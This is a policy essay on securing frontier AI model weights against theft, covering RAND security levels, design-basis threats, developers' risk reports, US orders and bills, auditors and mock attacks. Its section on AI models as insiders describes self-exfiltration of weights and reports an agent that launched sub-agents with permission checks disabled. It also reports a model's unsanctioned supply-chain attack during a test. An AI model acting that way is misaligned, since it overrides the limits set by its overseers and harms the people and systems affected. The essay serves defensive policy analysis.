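The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed on details of SL3, and disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that a company must cut the number of people who can access the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or impractical. The scale is therefore least reliable for the attackers governments fear most. RAND also warned that its lists of measures were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

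### What developers have promised

Most developers' safety policies cover weight security in some form. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, found it in 11 of them. But a promise to protect weights means little unless the company names the attackers it intends to stop.

Anthropic has named them. In May 2025 Anthropic described its "ASL-3" safeguards, a stronger set for its more dangerous models, and aimed the security measures at attackers who don't work for a state. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic kept that aim and put three groups out of scope:

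- state programmes that specifically target the company;
- about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state, which can develop new ways to attack through unknown software flaws;
- sophisticated insiders.

The last group, sophisticated insiders, is larger than its name suggests. A footnote defines it as people who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Because the definition depends on access rather than skill, it covers the employees best placed to steal the weights. The company puts obstacles in their way, such as requiring a second employee to approve access, but it doesn't claim that these would stop them.

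Anthropic lists ten controls in the February report, including limits on outgoing data, a ban on running unapproved software on employees' devices, and a fresh login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts. Several of the controls match items in RAND's benchmarks for SL3 and above.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covered the company's next risk report on 14 August. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company again excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of unknown flaws. It added that no frontier developer could yet stop them, and gave three reasons to expect stopping them to get harder. Developers keep adding data centres whose operators have uneven security. AI is improving faster than defences. As developers block other ways of copying a model's abilities,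 such as distillation, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

Anthropic's stated reason for excluding state attackers has also changed. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an earlier version of the company's policy that excluded state programmes because testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that stopping them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The list of excluded attackers stayed much the same between the two statements, while the models became far more capable. Both reasons may have been true when written, but the justification shifted from how much danger a theft would pose to what the company can manage.

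Anthropic asks more of the whole industry than it has achieved itself. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a review by the blogger thezvi, version 3 of the company's safety policy recommends that developers protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and names SL4. The July edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still has a separate section of recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets out the company's own plans and lists preventing theft among the areas where the company must "quickly and dramatically improve". Anthropic may sincerely want a rule that binds everyone, because a company that paid for SL4 alone would lose ground to rivals that didn't.

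SL4 may also be too low for the most capable future models. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI safety work will involve, argued that SL4 would stop routine state operations but not top-priority ones. States would probably give top priority to stealing a model that could transform an economy or an army, so the models that most need protection are also the most likely to attract OC5 attackers.

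### The assessments reported in December 2026

Accounts of the *Financial Times* report of 4 December on OpenAI and Anthropic differ slightly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the rating as SL3 or just below, while Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) puts both companies below SL3. Faisal reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper they were "not even fully" at SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the story.

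Anthropic's objection that the reviewers had no access to its internal systems is fair. Reviewers outside a company can't see whether a second person really approves each copy of the weights. But they can't see hidden weaknesses either, so the rating could have been too high as easily as too low.

On one point, Anthropic's own documents support a rating below SL3. RAND put criminal gangs and disgruntled employees in the same class because stopping either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. A company that could stop the gangs but not an employee with access to the weights would meet only half the definition. A regulator would learn more from separate ratings for each threat.

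Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the companies' spending on security didn't match what they say about the risks. According to Faisal, she thought they could do much more and should be required to.

### A design-basis threat for one group of models

A security level is a goal for the defender, whereas a DBT describes the attacker. Turning OC4 into a DBT means specifying how many attackers there are, what equipment they have and what inside help they get. The sketch below is for models whose developers can't rule out that the model would substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. The figures are illustrative, chosen to suit an OC4 attacker.

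| Element | What the developer must be able to defeat |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A foreign intelligence service running a standard operation |
| Resources | 100 specialists, $10 million and three software flaws unknown to the vendors |
| Time | One year, with repeated attempts |
| Insider | One employee with access to systems that process the weights, actively helping |
| Supplier | Control of one supplier's product, or of one employee at the cloud provider |
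| AI agent | One agent on the developer's systems, working for the thief or on its own |
| Excluded | Top-priority state operations and military attack |

Suppose each unknown flaw defeats one layer of security, as do the insider and the supplier. The attacker in the table could then get through five layers, so the developer would need six. RAND suggests only four for SL4, the security level that corresponds to this attacker's category, OC4. Six is only a rough figure because real layers aren't interchangeable, but a developer that met every item on the SL4 list might still fail to stop this attacker.

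The limit on outgoing data depends on how long the attack is assumed to last. If the weights take up two terabytes, a thief with a whole year could copy them at 0.23 gigabytes an hour. A limit below that rate would prevent the thief from finishing within the year, but 0.23 gigabytes holds only about 38 million words of plain text, or about four words for each user of a service with ten million users in an hour. The developer would therefore have to send customers' answers through a separate channel, check that they contained nothing else, and apply the strict limit to all other traffic. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

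Repeated attempts matter more for AI weights than for nuclear sites, because a hacker abroad can try again after failing, while attackers who fail at a nuclear site will probably die or go to prison. If a company's defences stop 95 percent of operations, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>). A design-basis threat that described only one attempt would therefore overstate the company's security.

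The budget figure can mislead because, as RAND points out, states reuse tools across many operations, so one more attack can cost far less than developing it from nothing. The European code's limit of €1 million is therefore a poor guide to what an intelligence service can do if it paid for its tools years ago. A DBT should list the tools and access the thief already has.

The supplier line would also let a regulator settle, in one sentence of a DBT, an argument that company policies have left open. The LessWrong post points out that weights are at most as secure as the cloud company that stores them. It argues that Anthropic had promised to resist corporate spies, including any at Google, Amazon or Microsoft, and probably couldn't. Anthropic's deputy security chief added a note to the post. Part of the dispute was whether such spies counted among the highly sophisticated attackers whom the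 policy excluded.

In April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that contractors at its data-labelling suppliers had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The key let them use Mythos Preview, a restricted model and one of Anthropic's most capable, for about two weeks. Bloomberg reported unauthorised use that month, which may be the same incident. The contractors had more access than their jobs should have given them, but nobody took the weights.

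The DBT would have to apply before a model goes on sale. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. The company also told Axios that "Model 2", which its staff used heavily, was one of many exploratory models it didn't intend to release. A rule that began at release would never protect the weights of such a model.

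### Attacks that change faster than the rule

After September 2001, American reactors took just over three years to get a new DBT and meet it, while hackers can adopt a new technique in days. A DBT for AI weights could still be useful because it doesn't have to name particular flaws. RAND concluded that capable attackers probably hold several unreported flaws at any time. A DBT that specified "three unknown flaws in widely used products" would remain meaningful after vendors had fixed the current ones. The developer would have to protect the weights against any three such flaws, whichever products they were in.

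Descriptions based on people and money go out of date more quickly, because AI lets a smaller team do the same work. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026, describes attackers working faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. The Hacktron team that broke into OpenAI that month had only three people and used an Anthropic model, according to CBS News. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, adds that the break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme, so it was not a crime by a hostile group. But a regulator who ranked attackers by headcount would have put the team near the bottom of the scale.

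If a DBT describes ten professionals using the best available tools, the rule becomes stricter as the tools improve, without anyone revising it. That keeps it up to date, but the developer no longer knows what it has to build. If the DBT instead fixes the tools as of the day it was written, the developer has a stable target, but the rule gradually stops matching real attackers. A regulator could combine the two by keeping a stable list of attackers and issuing a short technical supplement every few months, with urgent changes in between. Companies would still need time to rebuild their systems, so the supplement would have to distinguish changes due in a week from those due in a year.

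### Secrecy and bargaining

The public part of a weight DBT could require the developer to stop a foreign intelligence service that has inside help. The government would probably withhold the number of flaws the attacker can exploit, the length of the operation and the amount of help from suppliers, for the same reason the NRC withholds its figures.

As with the nuclear DBT, outsiders couldn't tell whether the figures were strict enough. The companies' own reports already have this problem. Anthropic published its ten controls, but in August it redacted caveats on six of them, and readers can't tell which six, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Redacting such caveats is sensible, but it means readers know that the company limits outgoing data and don't know whether the limit has an exception big enough to let the weights through.

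A government could show the secret figures to a few people with security clearances who neither work for a developer nor write the rule, such as legislators' technical staff. These reviewers could say publicly whether the figures matched the intelligence without revealing the figures. This would be weaker than open debate, but better than relying on anonymous sources in a newspaper.

Developers would also push for a weaker design-basis threat, as the nuclear industry appeared to do before GAO's 2006 audit. RAND's interviews suggest how much influence they might have. Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, 14 worked for frontier AI companies, another four had done so before, and only six were national security officials. RAND needed the companies' knowledge, and there is no sign that they distorted the scale. But a regulator that consulted the same group on a binding rule would be asking many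 of its advisers how much their employers should have to spend.

The NRC's later reform, which separated the first threat assessment from the industry's comments, would also help here. If the regulator decided that a company need not stop a particular attack, it should keep the attack in its description of the threat and record it as a known gap. Otherwise, later drafts could omit attacks just because companies can't stop them yet.

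### An AI model as the insider

AI agents now do much of the work inside AI companies, and some have access to sensitive systems. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an explanation of Anthropic's August report, lists eight ways a model might cause catastrophic harm by acting against its developer. In one, the model copies its own weights to an outside computer. In another, it keeps running inside the company's systems without the company's knowledge.

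Unlike a human insider, a model has no criminal record to check, and the company may be running thousands of copies of it. If one copy can request access to the weights and another can approve it, requiring two parties to agree offers little protection. The DBT could address this by requiring a human approver and assuming that all copies of a model may fail in the same way. The company also shouldn't rely only on copies of a model to monitor each other.

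The explanation's author finds some of Anthropic's arguments on misalignment hand-wavy, but reports that the company considers catastrophic harm from a model copying itself out unlikely, partly because it expects to notice in time. An incident in the same report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, gives some reason to doubt that it would. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Monitoring didn't cover these agents, and staff found out only because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake, though it has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would probably have prevented the agent from bypassing the permission checks.

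No model is publicly known to have stolen its own weights from a developer. Including AI agents in the DBT would still make sense, because a human thief could take control of one. The same limits on an agent's access would help whether it was acting on its own aims or a thief's.

### Dividing the defence between company and state

American reactor licensees don't have to defend against an enemy state. A similar exemption for AI developers would mean they didn't have to protect model weights from the most capable thieves. A government could divide responsibility for that protection between itself and developers in at least four other ways.

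The law could make the company responsible for stopping everyone, including OC5 attackers. This is the simplest rule, and nobody could blame a theft on a gap between two organisations. But no company could comply soon. RAND expects some of the necessary work to take years and to require help from national security agencies. If the law forbade a company to train its most dangerous models until it had reached SL5, it would in effect impose a pause of unknown length. People who think these models are too dangerous to exist without such protection may welcome the pause. It would also leave foreign services with less to steal, though competitors abroad could keep working.

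Another possibility is to divide the attackers by strength. The company would have to stop everyone up to OC4, and the state would deal with OC5 by watching foreign services, warning their targets and punishing thefts. This resembles the nuclear arrangement, but punishment comes after the thief has the file. Warnings could help earlier if agencies shared them quickly and company staff were cleared to read them. The two classes are hard to tell apart during an attack, because the same intelligence service can run a standard operation (OC4) against the company in March and make it a top priority (OC5) in April.

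The state could also help the company defend itself by vetting employees, testing suppliers' hardware and lending specialists who know how foreign intelligence services operate, while the company paid and stayed responsible for the result. This is probably the best fit for SL4, because RAND says that a security team at that level needs experience with state attackers, which few private employers can supply. The arrangement has drawbacks. Officials who help to protect the weights may gain access to them, and foreign customers may not trust a model that an American agency helps to guard. RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state. It warns that companies would have a much harder time in countries whose agencies operate against domestic firms, but a government writing a DBT is unlikely to list its own agencies among the attackers.

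Finally, the state could keep the most dangerous models in its own secure facilities. SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence. In February 2026 Anthropic offered versions of Claude on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds to users with at least a Secret clearance, working from accredited networks. This is only a partial precedent, because the best model offered there was less capable than Anthropic's best public model at the time, and the users were a small, vetted group. A company couldn't serve millions of customers that way, so the arrangement suits a model that a government wants for itself or one too dangerous to sell.

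Someone has to pay for stronger security under all four arrangements, and ynet reports that it could be very expensive for the companies. Besides paying for guards and special hardware, an SL5 company has to put security ahead of keeping its service running, so it couldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair an urgent fault. Researchers would also lose time whenever they needed the weights. A common rule would at least place these burdens on domestic competitors at the same time.

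SL5 protection started today would probably arrive too late for today's models, but it could still protect their successors. A company therefore has to begin before it knows exactly what those successors will be able to do. RAND generally advises companies to finish one level before investing in the next, but makes an exception for companies that need several levels within a few years. Those companies may have to start the slowest SL4 and SL5 measures alongside the simpler ones.

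### The case against a fixed threat

Some security specialists would object to a DBT even if the regulator revised it often. General cybersecurity standards have been moving away from fixed levels. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework now lets each organisation define its own needs. RAND itself warns that a very prescriptive list can draw attention away from an organisation's particular weaknesses. A DBT lets a company choose its own defences, but it can narrow attention in the same way. A company that has prepared for an attack by 100 specialists exploiting three flaws may stop there, even though attackers have no reason to stay within those limits.

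The disagreement among RAND's experts is a more serious problem. A nuclear regulator can measure how long a door holds against a cutting torch, but no comparable test can show that a company would stop an intelligence service that has secret tools, and some experts think no company could. A company might then spend billions to meet a design-basis threat and be officially certified as secure when it was not.

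The alternative to naming an attacker is a general duty to keep up with the best available security. This duty adapts without revision, and companies can't treat the description of one attacker as the limit of their job. But it lets each company choose which attackers to defend against, as the companies' present policies do. Anthropic can install good controls and still exclude the most dangerous thieves from the scope of its security. Naming an attacker in the rule makes that choice visible and lets someone other than the company make it.

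A DBT is easiest to justify for OC3, where experts mostly agree on what works. A government could now require developers of the most dangerous models to stop criminal gangs, industrial spies and one employee with access to the weights. Two of the leading companies may not yet be able to do all of that, according to the companies themselves or people who have assessed them. For state attackers, the government could write a classified description and use it for planning without certifying that any developer could stop them. If a developer couldn't, officials would have to decide whether to help it, accept the risk or keep it from training the model. They could decide before the weights existed.

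## Who could inspect AI weight security

Once a rule specifies the kind of attacker an AI developer must be able to stop, someone has to check whether the developer can. The US federal government has no inspectors to do this. During 2026, the White House, members of Congress and AI developers proposed outside checks on frontier AI, most of which concern what a model can do. An examiner can assess that by sending the model questions, but has to inspect the developer's network, staff and suppliers to find out whether a thief could copy the weights.

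Laws that require the protection of AI weights are much more common than arrangements for checking it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international frontier AI rules from the think tank CSIS, found that nearly all of them require security measures such as protecting weights.

### An order without inspections

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Its stated policy includes protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but the order does not direct anyone to inspect a developer's own security.

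The order requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to set up a classified way to measure how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that none of this authorises a compulsory licence or permit.

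The government's access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. These conditions guard against leaks by the examiners but not against theft by someone inside the company. The weights may also have existed for months before the 30 days begin.

An inspectorate could still use the NSA's list. Under a graded approach, someone has to decide which models need the strongest protection, and the amount of computing used in training is only a crude guide. A test of hacking ability would identify some of the models that a foreign intelligence service would most want to steal, but it would miss a model that was mediocre at hacking and very good at designing pathogens.

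The White House had no plans to publish the details of its voluntary framework, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), so only participating companies would see them. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that the process covers only closed models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release the text. The government could do so and still withhold details that would help an attacker, as the NRC does.

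It is also unclear which agency would employ the examiners. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) pointed out that the order gives no role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that has tested models since the Biden administration. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), by November staff at the department's centre, evidently CAISI renamed, were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wants the work in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". That is a good argument for a regulator that answers to the public. But for weight security, the agency would also need intelligence about foreign hackers, and most of that comes from the national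 security agencies Trahan would rather not put in charge.

Officials can use export controls to restrict who has access to a model within days. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed an export licence to transfer its Mythos and Fable models, even to foreign nationals on its own staff in the United States. Someone had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide, and Commerce lifted the last of the controls on 30 June. However, the licence requirement didn't involve checking whether Anthropic's defences would stop a thief.

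### The auditors due by 31 December

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a short agreement with Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised to adopt internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee read the results.

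The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December, each company will form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold the first meeting of its board committee. The deadline for hiring the auditor is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards it is supposed to audit, and nobody has set a date for the audit to finish.

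The auditors don't appear to have to check protection against theft. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) says the accord calls for controls in areas "including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats". The accord followed a series of incidents in which companies' models hacked outside organisations during tests, and its wording is about that problem, though "cybersecurity" could be read to cover the weights. The December statement is narrower still. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that the auditor is "to monitor model safety" and that the controls should keep models from getting into systems "in unexpected ways". Those words would arguably cover a model that copied its own weights to an outside computer, but they would not cover an employee who carried the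 weights out on a drive.

This gap is strange because Jay Clayton, who chairs the SI Force, is also the director of national intelligence and oversees the agencies that know most about the foreign services likely to steal a model.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nothing happens to a company that misses a deadline. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer whom AFP interviewed, asked who would punish companies that didn't comply, although he also thought they couldn't simply ignore such a code. Elon Musk said the executives had more or less agreed to grade each other's homework. Still, an auditor already working inside a company could inspect weight security if a later law, or the company itself, added it to the contract.

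### The bills before Congress

Rep. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, circulated the summer's first federal draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, in June. It would have given CAISI a legal basis and had it write voluntary security standards, according to Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the draft would also have required studies on the security of weights and data centres.

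In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. It called for independent audits and duties that depended on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support.

By December the revised FRONTIER Act had two stronger rivals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Under all three bills, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run a system of evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models. None would override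 stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its yearly audit.

| Measure | Who would examine the model | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA and other agencies | None, developers volunteer |
| September accord | An auditor hired by the company | None |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | The government could block a dangerous model, but would set no binding safety standards |
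| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Developers must give full access before release |

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the last of these on 18 September. As Mills describes it, the NSA would look for models that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The NSA probably understands foreign hackers better than any auditor does, so it could also test the company's defences, but the bill would have it test only the models.

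Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would be in the best position to check weight security too, because they would already work on the premises. Hashim and colleagues say the evaluators would test models before both internal use and release. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists theft among the harms that can occur before release. An AI regulator could instead use MONITOR's licence to make an approved security plan a condition of release, as the NRC does for a reactor licence, although the weights would already exist by then.

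Most of SAFE's measures would begin 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed the bill in June 2027, they would start in December 2028. The exception is the commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model, which would take effect almost immediately. The bill's sponsors were still asking for advice on the text in November, according to Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), so there is time to add inspections against theft.

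Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, proposes that federal experts write standards and that models undergo an independent audit against them before release. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists catastrophic risks the standards must cover, from cyberattacks to agents that escape a test environment, but the list doesn't include theft of the model.

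### What the developers want

Most developers now accept some outside checking. They disagree with their critics about who should choose the checker and how much power it should have.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the developer as long as the amount didn't depend on the result (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). They would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk. But they wouldn't need a licence, and they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would then compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic promised to rewrite the draft's wording on state laws, which is a separate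 complaint.

In June, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would turn the laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law, stop states from adding their own, and strengthen CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The framework would presumably include the Illinois audit, so an outsider would check whether developers nationwide kept their own promises. It would also carry over the weakness of those laws, which let developers decide what to promise.

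Two former White House advisers, Dean Ball from the Trump administration and Ben Buchanan from Biden's, have asked Congress to mandate third-party audits of developers' safety claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. Buchanan also advises Anthropic, so he isn't quite an outsider. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies go further in a letter to Senate leaders, writing that audits must be "both mandatory and conducted independently", against standards set by the government.

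The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has long experience of testing frontier models. In October it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which gives its view of the challenges facing developers. Such advice can come out much faster than a law, and a company's engineers may read it more willingly than a regulation. But a company can ignore it without breaking any rule, which was also a weakness of the voluntary chemical programme ChemLock.

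### Government inspectors on site

Government inspectors don't risk losing a fee if they report problems. They can hold security clearances, read the classified part of a design-basis threat and compare it with what they see. If they work at the company all year, they also learn which rules the staff follow. For example, they could notice that an engineer props open the server room door once a visiting auditor has left.

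Qualified inspectors would be hard to find. They would need to understand large computing clusters, attacks by intelligence services and the shortcuts employees take. Few people know all of that, and AI companies can pay them several times a government salary. Five inspectors at each of the six companies that signed the accord would make 30, close to the size of the whole European unit that evaluates frontier models. Each would need a clearance before seeing the classified threat. Duball reports that Trump said of outside checks, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". He was referring to the complexity of the models, but complexity also makes the systems that store them hard to inspect.

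Thirty people is still a small programme by federal standards, far smaller than the one CISA ran for chemical sites. Keeping them would be difficult, and an inspector who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to understate its faults. A law could require inspectors to wait two years before taking such a job, but that would also deter some of the people the government most needs to hire.

Government inspectors may not be independent either. Federal agencies use the same companies' models, which could create a conflict of interest like the one at Y-12. The White House is also close to CAISI's staff, and an administration counting on the AI industry for economic growth may not want to hear that a leading company has failed an inspection. Inspectors would be harder to overrule quietly if they had to send their findings to Congress as well as to their superiors.

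### Licensed private auditors

Private auditors could start sooner, and a firm that works for several developers can see when one has solved a problem the others still have. Their weakness is that they depend on the developers they audit for income. If two firms are equally skilled, but one is known for finding five serious faults in a typical audit and the other for finding only one, a developer that chooses its own auditor has an obvious reason to hire the second. There are also only about six large clients, so a firm that lost one would lose about a sixth of the market.

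A ban on fees that depend on the result, like the one in Illinois, doesn't stop developers from rewarding lenient auditors. A regulator could solve most of this problem by licensing a pool of auditors, assigning one to each developer and setting the fee, which the developer would pay into a common fund. The regulator could also repeat a few audits with its own staff, which would make losing a licence a real threat. If it rechecked one in five at random, an auditor that hid a serious weakness in each of ten audits would have an 89 percent chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>).

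An audit that samples records is more likely to catch a repeated failure than a single one. If a developer grants 10,000 requests for access to its weights in a year and fails to get the required second approval for 1 percent of them, an auditor who reads 60 randomly chosen records has only a 45 percent chance of finding at least one faulty record. Reading 300 records raises the chance to 95 percent. But if just one of the 10,000 requests came from a spy, a sample of 300 would have only a 3 percent chance of including it. Software can check every record for missing approvals, but it is less help in finding a spy whose request looks like all the others.

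Private auditors would also need clearances if part of the threat description were secret. Without them, an auditor could confirm that the developer had installed the security measures it promised, but could not judge whether they would stop a foreign intelligence service. Clearing a few firms is possible, and defence contractors already employ many cleared people, but requiring clearances would reduce the number of available auditors, which competition is supposed to increase.

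### Mock attacks

A mock attack would directly test whether a developer's security works. Hired hackers would try to reach the weights by the routes that a design-basis threat describes. The developer could store a decoy, a file of random numbers the same size as the weights, behind the same protection. The attack would succeed if the hackers got the decoy out of the building or the network. Using a decoy avoids creating another copy of the real weights that the developer would have to guard.

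A mock break-in would be easier to run without notice at an AI company than at a nuclear plant, because no live ammunition would be involved. The mock attackers could begin on any night within a three-month period. A few people at the company would still have to know about the exercise, so that they could stop it if it threatened customers' service and tell the police that the break-in was a drill.

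The hackers would need legal permission. Breaking into a computer without authorisation is a federal crime, and Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritise enforcing that law when attackers use AI. A developer can give permission for its own systems, but the weights are often stored in a cloud company's data centre. A law would have to require both companies to take part, or the test would leave out systems that a real thief would attack.

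Testers who get in have proved that a way in exists, but the developer learns much less if they fail. A few tests can miss a weakness, as at nuclear sites, and the testers also have less time and weaker tools than a foreign intelligence service.

Testers can make up for weaker tools by starting with some access already. Nobody wants to use up a real, unreported software flaw on an exercise, so the referees can give the testers control of a server and assume they got it through such a flaw. An employee can play the corrupt insider. The exercise then shows whether the remaining layers of defence, which matter most against a state, can stop the attack.

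Someone still has to choose which layers the exercise will assume an attacker can get past. If twelve systems protect the weights and the threat description allows three unknown flaws, there are 220 possible combinations, of which a yearly exercise might cover three or four. The developer has the least reason to pick the most damaging combination, despite knowing best which one it is. The referees should therefore get full access to the design and make the choice themselves, as the NRC has done with targets and routes at nuclear plants.

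Some parts of the threat can't be tested. Testers can't reasonably offer a real employee a large bribe, spend five years getting a spy promoted, or secretly alter a supplier's chips. For these, inspectors have to rely instead on documents, interviews and judgement.

### Nuclear safeguards that carry over

The testers shouldn't work for any company that designed or runs the defences. This is the easiest of the nuclear safeguards to copy, since there are many security firms and few developers. But the best testers will want to use AI models, and the strongest hacking models come from the companies they are testing. If a team used Claude to plan an attack on Anthropic, the plan could end up in Anthropic's logs. If the team used a rival's model instead, the rival might learn about Anthropic's weaknesses. Testers would do better to use a copy of a model that runs on government computers and keeps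 no records for its developer. OpenAI, at least, might agree to supply one, since its *Cybersecurity Action Plan* opposes confining strong cyber capabilities to a few selected organisations and counts security companies among the defenders.

In a mock attack on a developer, an AI attacker may also act on systems outside the agreed area. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out what AISI called an unsanctioned supply-chain attack during one of AISI's own tests. The referee would need a way to cut the model off from every system outside the area, and shouldn't rely on telling it to stay inside.

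Keeping test scenarios secret matters as much for AI as it did for the guards at Y-12. If a developer's security staff knew only that testers would start from a particular server, they could watch that server closely for a month and catch an attack they would normally miss. The people who know the plan should therefore have no part in detecting or stopping the attack.

A rule requiring AI developers to fix failures would need more detail than the one for nuclear sites. A nuclear plant that fails a security exercise can post extra guards that evening. A developer may need weeks to rebuild a system, during which a real thief could use the same route. The rule could require temporary protection within a day, such as blocking all but a few employees from the weights or lowering the limit on outgoing data, and a permanent repair by a fixed date. The testers should then try the same route again.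 Y-12 relied on temporary measures for so long that they became normal, so the temporary protection should have an expiry date. If the permanent repair isn't ready by then, the developer would have to take the weights off the affected system, even if that interrupted its service.

### Systems that change after the inspectors leave

A developer's software changes much faster than a concrete wall. If engineers make 200 changes a week to the systems around the weights, they will have made 5,200 within six months of an inspection. Most will be harmless, but one might open a connection that the inspectors had been told was closed.

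An inspector can't approve 200 security changes a week, so an AI regulator could adapt the NRC's rule on changes to security plans and make a short list of changes that always need approval, such as a higher limit on outgoing data, a new site that stores the weights, or a new group of employees who can read them. Engineers could make all other changes immediately and keep a record of them.

The developer could also send the regulator a few figures every day, such as the number of accounts that can read the weights, the time it takes to revoke access when someone leaves the company, and the number of devices that have missed a security update. If the number of accounts rose from 40 to 400 overnight, an inspector could ask about it the next morning instead of discovering it at the yearly audit. But developers would learn to keep these particular figures low, and the figures would miss any weakness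 that nobody had thought to count. They would therefore be a useful supplement to surprise visits and mock attacks but a poor substitute for them.

### Inspectors as a way in for thieves

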